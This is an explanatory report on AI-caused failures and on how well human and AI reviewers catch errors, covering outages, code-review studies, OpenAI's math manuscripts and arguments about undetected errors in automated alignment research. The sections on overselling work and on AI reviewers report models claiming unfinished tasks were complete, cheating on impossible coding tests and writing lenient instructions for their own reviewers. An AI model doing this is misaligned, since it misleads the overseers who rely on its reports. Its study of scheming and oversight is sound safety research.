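The Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026) reports that L3Harris instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the router was sound and called the outage "our vendor's error". He asked his department's inspector general to investigate the contractor and the FAA's oversight of it, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*.

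These explanations are partly compatible, since a technician can install a router badly in a network that also has a design flaw. Bedford himself spoke of "a dormant vulnerability" in the design. WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* reports that he also said procedures adopted after a similar router failure in 2009 had not been effective. None of the explanations involves AI or a security patch, and Bedford said early on that he had seen no evidence of an AI-related problem.

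JPMorgan's payments slowed for several hours on 16 November. The bank blamed a software bug and called the incident isolated. According to Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*, an FBI official traced the slowdown to a software release from that morning but did not call it a security patch. Some news reports listed outages at several banks, which probably overstates the problem. Bank of America and others said their own systems were working and their customers had trouble only with payments to or from JPMorgan.

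The US National Security Agency (NSA) also had trouble with an internal communications system. It publicly blamed planned maintenance, according to the Russian news report *Банковские руководители и АНБ представили в Конгрессе объяснение массовых сбоев* (2026).

### Did rushed patches contribute?

A popular explanation linked the outages to AI that finds security flaws. Companies use this AI to search their own software, then hurry to install patches before attackers find the same flaws. In this account, AI leads people to change their systems faster, but the mistake that causes the outage can still come from a person or ordinary software.

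The pace of software changes has increased. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to figures from the security company Qualys (The Business Times, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, 2026). Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed (Forlini, *A failure of implementation*, 2026). Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, said the volume of software changes had risen to five to ten times its usual level, according to Inc. Russia.

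More changes should cause more outages, even if each change is as safe as before. Suppose, for illustration, that a bank makes 1,000 changes a month and one change in 10,000 causes a serious outage. It will have about one serious outage every ten months. If it makes 10,000 changes a month, it will have about one a month. If hurried testing also doubles the risk of each change, it will have about two a month.

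Testing seems to have suffered. Joe Slowik, a security researcher quoted in HeadTopics' *AI Accelerates Tech Outages Amid Rapid Patching Pressures*, says organisations used to have some time to validate a patch, but now often have too little.

Evidence about the individual outages is much weaker, and the strongest is for the NSA's. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, vice-chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA outage and to the banks' problems. This is consistent with the NSA's own explanation of planned maintenance, which can include installing patches.

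The Washington Sun also reported that bank chiefs and the NSA had blamed AI-driven patches in talks with Congress. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) and Forlini's article both repeat this report, so neither confirms it independently. Warner's office may have learned about the patches from the same talks.

Asked about the outages, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that patching might cause "a glitch", mentioned JPMorgan and compared the process to a vaccine (Phillips, 2026, *Bessent Downplays Bank Outage Fears*). He wanted to reassure customers, and fixing security flaws sounds better than releasing a bad update. The head of the national bank regulator called the outage isolated but planned an investigation (Kitson, 2026, *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs*).

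Microsoft's outage came from a fix, though not obviously a rushed one. In its first public statement, Microsoft linked the problem to a network capacity upgrade, and it installed the July fix gradually over several weeks. The slow release did not prevent the outage because the dangerous combination of load and lost capacity did not occur until November. Testing on the newer machines might have helped more than waiting longer.

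Inc. Russia reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found no public proof that patches for AI-found flaws had caused all of these incidents. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress there was no indication that the outages were related. Rushed patches probably contributed to the NSA's outage and may have contributed to JPMorgan's. The evidence linking them to Microsoft's outage is weak, and there seems to be no evidence linking them to the FAA's.

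Slower patching is also risky, because attackers may exploit a flaw while engineers test the repair. Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage* reports that Microsoft now wants urgent security fixes to reach its systems worldwide within an hour, whereas an earlier fix took five to six days. Not every flaw needs that speed. According to the security company VulnCheck, attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of the about 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, or roughly 1.4%. Companies could test most patches properly if they could tell in advance which flaws attackers would exploit.

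### Why it is hard to blame AI, or clear it

Software rarely carries a label showing who or what wrote it. Ries points out that when a developer accepts AI-written code, the project's records usually list it under the developer's name. An investigator can therefore find the faulty line and still not know whether a person or an AI wrote it.

To say that AI caused a failure, an investigator has to know that AI produced the faulty work, and also judge whether a person doing the same job would have made the same mistake and whether someone would have caught it. That judgment is easier for Deloitte's references than for Moltbook's database setting.

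AI can also contribute to a failure without writing anything. Forlini asks whether the security tools had exaggerated the danger of some flaws, or recommended so many changes at once that people approved them without proper checks. Answering this would require records of what the tools recommended and what the engineers saw, which companies seldom publish.

The people who know the most about a failure often have a reason to favour one explanation. Sheldon Jacobson, a computer scientist quoted in Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*, suggested that the FAA and L3Harris might be giving different accounts to avoid liability. A company that skipped its tests may find it convenient to blame AI, and a company that sells AI has an interest in denying that AI was at fault.

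Denials can also be narrower than they sound. Microsoft first called its outage "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI" (quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained*, 2026). People feared an AI-driven attack at the time, and the statement could be true even if a programmer had used AI to help write the July fix. According to El Cronista's summary of the later report, Microsoft made a broader denial, ruling out the use of AI tools. That counts against AI involvement, though nobody outside the company seems to have checked it.

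The known cases are also a biased sample. Schlicht talked openly about having AI write his code, Lemkin posted about his project as he worked on it, and Grassley asked the judges to explain their errors. Similar mistakes by people who didn't disclose using AI would look like ordinary human errors, so the public record probably understates how often AI-produced work fails.

### What vendor surveys can show

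The debugging company Undo surveyed 300 engineering leaders at large US and British companies about their use of AI coding tools. Of these, 81% said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to such tools in the previous six months (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*).

Undo sells debugging tools, so it gains if companies worry about bugs. But the figure would prove little even if a neutral body had collected it. Suppose a company has four incidents in six months and uses AI in half of its software changes. If AI doesn't affect the risk, the chance that at least one incident involves an AI-assisted change is still 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. A high percentage may therefore show only that companies use AI a lot and have regular incidents.

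The survey relies on the leaders' judgement of whether an incident was linked to AI, and it covers companies with complicated, critical software, where failures are probably more common. A more useful study would compare failure rates for AI-written and human-written changes of similar size and difficulty, using investigators who did not know which changes AI had written. It would also record how serious each incident was, since an outage of a few minutes and the loss of a hospital's records would both count in Undo's 81%.

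### Harm so far

| Event | Main documented harm |
|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Six massive overdoses, several of them fatal |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | A spacecraft lost |
| MCAS | 346 people killed in two crashes |
| Moltbook | Tokens, email addresses and private messages exposed |
| Replit | A live database deleted, then restored |
| Deloitte | A corrected report and a partial refund |
| The judges' rulings | Two rulings withdrawn |

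Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet error is the older case most similar to the Deloitte report, because both involved wrong information in a document meant to guide policy. Deloitte's errors became known within months, and there is no sign that any government changed a policy because of them.

Microsoft's outage caused more harm than all four AI cases together. International Business Times Australia reports that some British hospitals cancelled operations and had trouble with urgent cancer referrals. One consulting firm estimated the economic losses at about $7 billion. A delayed referral could shorten a patient's life, but the reports do not document such a case. The evidence also does not show that AI caused the defect. Aircraft already in the air during the ground stop landed safely.

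Families have sued AI companies over suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. Those lawsuits concern what a chatbot said to a vulnerable person, which is a different problem from technical work that somebody relied on without checking.

The toll is low partly because people used the AI's work in places like social networks, where a wrong setting exposes messages but doesn't kill anyone, as it can on a radiation machine. Even the Therac-25 had a long safe record before its first overdose, so a short record without deaths is weak evidence of how safe AI-written software would be in machines that could hurt people.

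## How well reviewers catch errors in AI-produced work

More work means more escapes, even if AI makes no more mistakes than people do and reviewers stay as careful as before.

### Twice as many code changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed evidence on the volume of code changes. It covers 802 developers at one software company and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The average active developer's monthly changes more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-authored.

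AI probably did not cause the whole increase. When He et al. compared developers with their colleagues in the same month, they attributed to AI a rise of about 1.46 times. But every change needs checking, whatever caused the increase.

The number of errors that escape review equals the number of changes, times the share that contain an error, times the share of those errors that review misses. Suppose developers make 1,000 changes a month, 5% contain a serious error, and review misses 40% of those errors. Then 20 errors escape each month. With 2,090 changes a month and the same rates, about 42 escape.

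To keep the total at 20, the escape rate per change would have to fall to 1 / 2.09, or 48%, of its old value. If AI made errors as often as people had, reviewers could miss only 19% of them instead of 40%. The whole company's output grew more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, so its escape rate would have to fall to 32% of its old value. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so each one had more lines that could contain mistakes.

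### What flat revert rates show

Two common measures of quality barely moved. The company merged, or accepted, 91% of proposed changes before the increase and 85% after it, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. The share of reverts, changes that undo an earlier one, stayed about the same or fell slightly.

The merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because a company that reviews less strictly can accept more bad work. Reverts are better evidence because they happen after people have started using the code. If AI had suddenly made the company's software much worse, reverts should have become more common.

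But the number of escaped errors can rise while the revert rate stays flat. In the example above, suppose people notice and revert half of the escaped errors within a few weeks. They revert 10 of the original 1,000 changes and 21 of the later 2,090, which is 1% both times, although about twice as many errors escaped from the later changes. If people noticed only a third of the later errors, the same 1% rate would mean that about 63 had escaped.

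In the company's real figures, the share of changes that were reverted fell somewhat. He and his colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, while all changes rose to 1.8 times theirs. If reverts tracked escapes accurately, escapes per developer would still have grown by 40%.

Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than changes overall. AI may have introduced more bugs, or developers may finally have had time to fix old ones, and the company's records could not separate the two. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks, which counts slightly against the first explanation. None of these measures includes faults that nobody has noticed yet.

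### Too few reviewers

The number of people reviewing code grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many changes to review. The company used automated reviewers for much of the extra work.

| Share of changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Since the company was also making 3.1 times as many changes, the number without human review rose about ninefold. People reviewed more code than before, but not enough to keep up with the increase in changes.

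Reviewers do not seem to have trusted AI code more than human code. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-authored were as likely to get a human review as the others. The AI-labelled changes also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to acceptance. The fall in human review therefore probably came from the volume of work.

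Other studies disagree about how closely people read AI's code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of five coding agents drew more comments than people's changes did, but were accepted faster. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes people made with AI's help closed without an explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code got their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

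*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, and the typical rate for AI-written changes was 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors may explain it. Human comments per thousand lines of code also declined, which suggests reviewers paid less attention to each line.

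### Automation bias

Reviewers may also miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. A reviewer makes an error of commission by approving a faulty change because its AI-written description is convincing, and an error of omission by missing a problem because they stopped looking when an AI reviewer found nothing.

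*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public for errors of commission. Participants first answered an identification question themselves, then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. They switched to an AI's wrong answer 3.9% of the time in one group and 9.0% in the other.

Those rates may underestimate the rates in ordinary review, because everyone in the experiment decided on an answer before seeing the AI's, which reduces overreliance. A code reviewer usually sees the AI's finished work first. The experiment also did not measure errors of omission, which may matter more when people rely on an AI to tell them where to look.

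The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

In code review, approving a change can take one click, while objecting means writing an explanation. At the company He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled, while their reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. The increase in approvals without comment is consistent with automation bias but does not prove it, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to add.

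Asking the AI to explain itself doesn't reliably help reviewers catch errors. *Trusting the Tool* reviews research that reports that explanations can increase overreliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A reviewer can quickly check a list-sorting program by running it, but checking a long analysis may take almost as much work as redoing it.

### AI that oversells its work

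Reviewers can work faster if the author tells them what is unfinished or doubtful. In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that AI models often failed to do this. He based this on his own experience, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

On large tasks that were hard to check, he found that the models often skipped difficult parts and then claimed to have finished. Their reports listed everything they had done but barely mentioned what was missing. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published AI experiment and test some variations, it often left out substantial parts without telling him. If he asked directly whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically answered that it had not. A reviewer could ask that question with almost no effort, though the answer might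 not always be right.

This is one researcher's experience, not a measured error rate. Greenblatt often gave the models unusually difficult tasks and let them run for a long time without supervision, which he thinks made the problem more common. He gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, but expected it to last longer on work where experts often disagree about what is right.

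It is unclear whether to call these failures honest errors. Greenblatt says he would consider a human colleague who behaved this way "pathologically dishonest". But he doubts the models were pursuing a hidden goal, and suspects their training had rewarded work that looked finished. Either way, the reviewer gets a report that hides the places most likely to contain errors.

### Two AI papers and their expert reviewers

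Few reviewers know a research question as well as someone who has spent months on it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credit, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded each agent's paper as if it had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

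The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing most technical problems without help, but their reasoning was poor. One agent tested a few ways to detect when a model was working with unfamiliar data, found that they failed, and concluded that no method of that general kind had an advantage. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

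David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, thought its results came from choices the agent had made after seeing the data, a common practice in psychology before the replication crisis. The agents do not seem to have meant to mislead anyone. Kirgis and colleagues searched the agents' logs and code and found no sign of hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had even dropped attractive positive claims when further tests did not support them.

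The study covered only two papers, too few to show how often AI research is wrong. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same problems appeared.

Spotting a paper as weak as these is easier than finding one wrong step in a good paper. Ordinary reviewers also know less about the question and have less time. In two experiments, NeurIPS gave the same submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If the conference had run the process again, it would have rejected about half of the papers it accepted.

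### AI as the reviewer

If people cannot read everything, AI could do more of the checking. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues asked for reviews from a separate AI that saw only the finished paper, and from three outside AI tools. Across fifteen rounds of revision, the separate AI never recommended acceptance. It also raised many of the same objections as the human experts, including that one agent had tested hand-picked examples and the other had drawn too broad a conclusion.

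The reviews did not help much. They mixed the most serious flaws with many minor ones, and the agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. One of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave that recommendation too much weight.

It is also unclear how accurate the AI reviewers were. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. A better test would include good papers too, or plant known errors, as Panko did with spreadsheets.

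Greenblatt found that AI reviewers assessed simple cases reasonably well but could be surprisingly easy to fool. Some accepted reports of success when the work had failed, occasionally even after he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Models sometimes wrote instructions for their own reviewers that called for a less critical review. His experience suggests that reviewers should see the work before the author's account of it, and that someone other than the author should write their instructions.

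*Trusting the Tool* tests whether AI systems that search code for security flaws rely too much on other software's reports that the code is safe. Such overreliance would resemble automation bias, the tendency of people to trust machines too much. The paper borrows remedies from research on people, such as requiring the AI to record its judgement before it sees the tool's result.

He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate automated code reviewers. In their study, an AI reviewed 84% of the changes, but nobody knows what share of the errors it caught.

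### Do different models make different mistakes?

A second model is most useful as a reviewer if it does not share the first one's blind spots. Ron and colleagues tested programs written by AI agents and found 158 pairs from different agents in which each program failed at least once. In 87 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on many more tasks, 224 problems from programming contests. They counted the failures that two programs had in common and compared that count with the number expected by chance. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, they should share F₁ × F₂ / T failures on average, so two programs that each fail 10 of 100 tests should share one. The real programs shared far more failures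 than expected by chance.

Nogueira and colleagues also had groups of programs vote on the answer. Single programs were fully correct 88% of the time, and groups of five were correct 91% of the time. This improvement was only 44% of what voting would have achieved if the programs had failed independently, in which case groups of five would have been correct about 95% of the time (calculated from the rounded results). When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible improvement. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions.

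The formula treats all tests as equally hard, so some of the overlap may come from difficult tests that any programmer would be likely to fail. Nogueira and colleagues analysed unusual inputs separately to reduce this problem. But the reason for the shared failures doesn't matter to someone relying on the vote.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models both got a question wrong, more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had disclosed no connection between them. More accurate models make fewer errors, but a second model may be less likely to disagree with the wrong answers that remain.

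These studies measure whether models make the same mistakes when doing a task, but they don't test the models as reviewers. A model might write a faulty program and still notice the same fault in someone else's version, especially if it can run the code. Shared mistakes are a good reason to doubt that AI reviewers are independent, but finding out how many errors they all miss requires testing them on review itself.

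### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Mathematicians can avoid some of these problems with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. One widely used proof assistant is Lean, which works roughly like this:

1. A person or an AI writes the definitions and the theorem in Lean's formal language.
2. They write a proof in the same language.
3. Lean checks that each step follows from the definitions, the accepted axioms and earlier results.
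4. If any step does not follow, Lean rejects the proof.

If Lean accepts a complete proof, the theorem as written follows from the definitions and axioms it uses, unless Lean itself has a fault. It doesn't matter how careless the author was or how convincing the explanation sounds. As Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* explains, a mathematician then only has to understand what the theorem says, which is usually much less work than checking the proof.

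But the formal theorem may differ from what its author intended. Suppose an AI claims to have proved that every computer network of a certain type is secure, but its definition of that type accidentally requires two properties that no network can have together. The theorem is then true because no such networks exist, and Lean will accept a correct proof of it, even though it doesn't apply to any real network.

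In engineering terms, Lean provides verification but not validation. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* also notes that mathematicians still have to assess a result's assumptions and significance. Lean cannot check claims in the accompanying paper that nobody has translated into its language. Much technical work also depends on facts that no proof can establish, such as how fast a pilot will react.

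### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

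OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. Lean would normally reject a proof with that kind of mistake, so the faulty argument presumably had no complete Lean proof.

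OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Some needed repairs to their proofs, others needed clearer assumptions, and one needed an updated citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Some of the manuscripts corrected since the release had errors that invalidated their conclusions.

Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Infobae credits experts, citing Scientific American, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit. If OpenAI found them, it could probably have done so before publication, since finding them took less than a day.

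Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but that is only the share withdrawn after one day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious ones, in some of the proofs that Lean has not checked. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts connected to his field and found that only one had a Lean proof.

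Without a Lean proof, an expert has to read the argument. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier test on ten research-level problems, acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Mohammed Abouzaid, who helped organise that test, says in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that AI proofs can contain mistakes no human who understood the terminology would make. Experts may therefore have to check steps they could safely skip in a colleague's work.

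Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first. That would have given other mathematicians less to check at once, but it would have delayed results that may well be correct. Formal checking can be fairly quick for an AI. Mint reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop its proposed solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it. But more than half of the main results in the October release still had no Lean proof seven weeks later, so formal checking may be harder for other kinds of mathematics, or OpenAI may not have prioritised it.

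People check results much more slowly than AI produces them. OpenAI says the average result used about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. If half of the 722 manuscripts each needed a week of an expert's time, checking that half would take one person about seven years.

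## The argument that undetected AI errors could cause a catastrophe without scheming

The harm in all the historical cases was limited. A faulty radiation machine could injure only the patient in the room, and a faulty airliner could kill only the people on board or in its path. People could also prevent further harm once they understood the error. Hospitals could switch off the Therac-25, airlines could ground the 737 MAX, and economists could correct a spreadsheet. An error could do far more harm if it led people to build something they could not switch off or correct.

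Some researchers think that a mistaken safety judgement about a very capable AI could be an error of this kind. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Abram Demski (2025) quotes a version by AI safety researcher John Wentworth. In Wentworth's story, a company asks one of its AI systems how to make a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, safe. The answer looks right at first glance but is wrong, and the company cannot test it without building the superintelligence and risking everyone's lives. The company trusts the answer, builds an unsafe superintelligence and discovers the mistake too late, or never. Wentworth thinks a typical AI catastrophe would happen this way rather than through an early AI scheming against its makers.

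The AI that gives the wrong answer in this story has no hidden objective, but its successor might. The mistake gets a dangerous system past the checks, which then does the harm. So the story does not show that a catastrophe could happen without any AI intending harm.

### From a wrong assessment to a catastrophe

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, set out the argument in more detail in May 2026. They examine a plan to automate alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Each generation of AI would help people study the next one and combine all the evidence into an overall safety assessment, which Bowkis and colleagues treat as an estimate of the probability that the new system is not scheming. If the risk looks low enough, the developer deploys the system, which then helps to assess its successor.

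This plan could fail because an AI sabotages the research. It could also fail because nobody finds a way to make the next system safe, in which case the researchers would at least know that they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and consider researchers who think they have succeeded but are wrong. Their argument has five main premises:

1. Developers will rely on an overall safety assessment when they decide whether to deploy a new system.
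2. Producing the assessment involves hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear criteria of success and on which human judgement of the result is systematically flawed.
3. Research on these tasks will contain systematic errors that reviewers miss, whether people or AI systems do the work.
4. Errors in AI research will probably be harder to spot than errors in human research.
5. Trial and error will not reliably correct a wrong assessment, because developers may deploy a dangerous system before they discover the mistake.

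If all five are true, research could pass extensive human checks and strongly indicate that a system is safe when it is not.

Bowkis and colleagues also assume that a misaligned superintelligence could do harm that people would be unable to stop. They acknowledge that experts disagree about how great this danger is, but they do not defend the assumption. If it is false, a wrong assessment might still lead to a serious accident, but the developer could switch the system off and try again.

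### Judgements without an answer key

Much AI research is easy to check. A researcher who wants a model to be better at mathematics can train it and check its score on a test. The equivalent test of alignment would be too dangerous, because it would mean giving a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and seeing whether it did.

Researchers therefore use indirect evidence. They test whether the system answers honestly, look for warning signs in its internal workings, and try safety methods on weaker models. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about a stronger system in real use.

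A task can lack written criteria and still be easy to supervise. Most people cannot define exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but they can reliably tell when one does. Bowkis and colleagues think that many research judgements are harder to supervise. Their example is the luminiferous aether, a substance that 19th-century physicists widely believed carried light waves, despite a lack of evidence. Physicists gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

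The example supports the premise that expert judgement can be wrong for a long time, but it also shows that experiments can eventually correct it. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, and say that correction works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in fields like psychology, as the replication crisis showed. Their argument therefore depends heavily on the fifth premise, that developers of very powerful AI cannot wait for experience to correct them.

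Some tasks look easy to check but contain many small judgements. An AI that tests another system for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviour to look for, what situation to create and how to interpret the response. At first, people would make the most important judgements themselves, such as whether the tests covered enough situations. Later, AI systems would propose the research directions and write much of the safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues compare people at that stage to a funding body judging the results of a grant.

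### Would AI errors be harder to spot?

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI errors would be hard to detect. The most important is probably that developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of. This training removes the errors that reviewers notice but can leave the rest.

As an invented example, suppose an AI's reports contain 100 errors and reviewers can see 60 of them. Training removes 90% of the visible errors and none of the others, leaving 6 visible errors and 40 invisible ones. Reviewers see a 90% improvement, but the total has fallen by only 54%, and 87% of the remaining errors are invisible to them. In practice, training might also remove some of the invisible errors by making the AI more careful in general.

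AI systems may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the system being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this.

This reason is weaker than it seems. Boeing's reviewers missed the danger of MCAS partly because they shared the designers' assumption about pilots. If AI systems make mistakes that people would never make, human reviewers won't share the misconceptions behind them. Reviewers may still fail to look in the right place, but if they do look there, they have a good chance of noticing the mistake.

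Errors in AI research could go undetected for three reasons. There may be too much research for people to review, the AI systems that produce it may be too similar to catch each other's mistakes, and a method for controlling a superintelligence might depend on arguments that people cannot follow. Existing studies give some support to the first two reasons. Code changes at one company outgrew its supply of reviewers, and different AI models often fail on the same inputs.

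Mistakes could also spread if AI systems design the measures of success. Today people usually decide how to score an alignment method, and AI systems try to raise the score. If an AI designs a flawed scoring method, every later study that tries to raise the score will have the same flaw.

Current models do produce misleading research. Bowkis and colleagues mention convincing but false mathematical proofs and Greenblatt's observation that models oversell incomplete work. They also cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time.

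These cases are good evidence that models misreport their work, but not that reviewers miss the misreporting, because people caught it every time. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The claim that AI errors will be harder to spot than human ones is mostly a forecast about harder tasks and more capable systems.

### Ten studies with one shared assumption

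A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system is not scheming. If the papers are independent, together they make scheming very unlikely. But they might all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and if that theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a safe system passes each study with probability 0.9 and a scheming system with probability 0.3. A single pass is then three times as likely from a safe system as from a scheming one. If the studies are independent, ten passes are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 times as likely from a safe system.

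Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the studies share a false assumption, and that a scheming system would then pass each one as often as a safe system does. The probability of ten passes is:

- for a safe system: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349
- for a scheming system: 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.0349

The ratio is only about 10 to 1. Almost all of the scheming system's chance of passing comes from the possibility that the assumption is false.

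| Studies passed | Ratio in favour of safety, independent studies | Ratio with a 10% chance of a shared false assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 9.6 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 20 | About 3.5 billion to 1 | 10 to 1 |

If the researchers initially put the chance that the system was scheming at 20%, ten independent passes would reduce it to about 1 in 236,000. With the possible shared error, they would reduce it only to about 1 in 41. A developer might reasonably deploy a system at the first level of risk but not at the second.

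More studies of the same kind cannot raise the ratio above 10 to 1, but one equally good study that did not depend on the assumption would raise it to about 30 to 1. Testing the assumption could help even more. If researchers reduced the chance that it was false from 10% to 1%, the ratio for the original ten studies would rise to almost 100 to 1.

The result therefore depends almost entirely on the 10%, the number researchers would find hardest to estimate. They can count passes and failures, but they have to judge how likely it is that a whole approach is mistaken, and they may not know all the shared assumptions.

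Bowkis and colleagues attribute such overlap to AI systems that may have the same training, human reviewers who may have the same biases, and the field's methods. The overlap can also change suddenly. For example, if a new system learned to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once.

Evidence would be easier to combine correctly if an assessment relied on a few key papers. But if an AI chose the papers, people would have to trust its judgement about which evidence mattered. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from engineers who write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Some of these engineers use diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. These diagrams can account for a shared assumption only if someone has identified it.

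### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Running the same task several times would expose some AI errors. How many depends on whether an AI tends to make the same mistake each time, which Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, set out to measure. They divided error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 100 and an AI gives 90, 100, 110 and 120 on four attempts. The average is 105, so the bias is 5 and its square is 25. The variance is 125. The squared bias and the variance add up to 150, the average squared error, and variance makes up 83% of that total. Hägele and colleagues call this share "error-incoherence".

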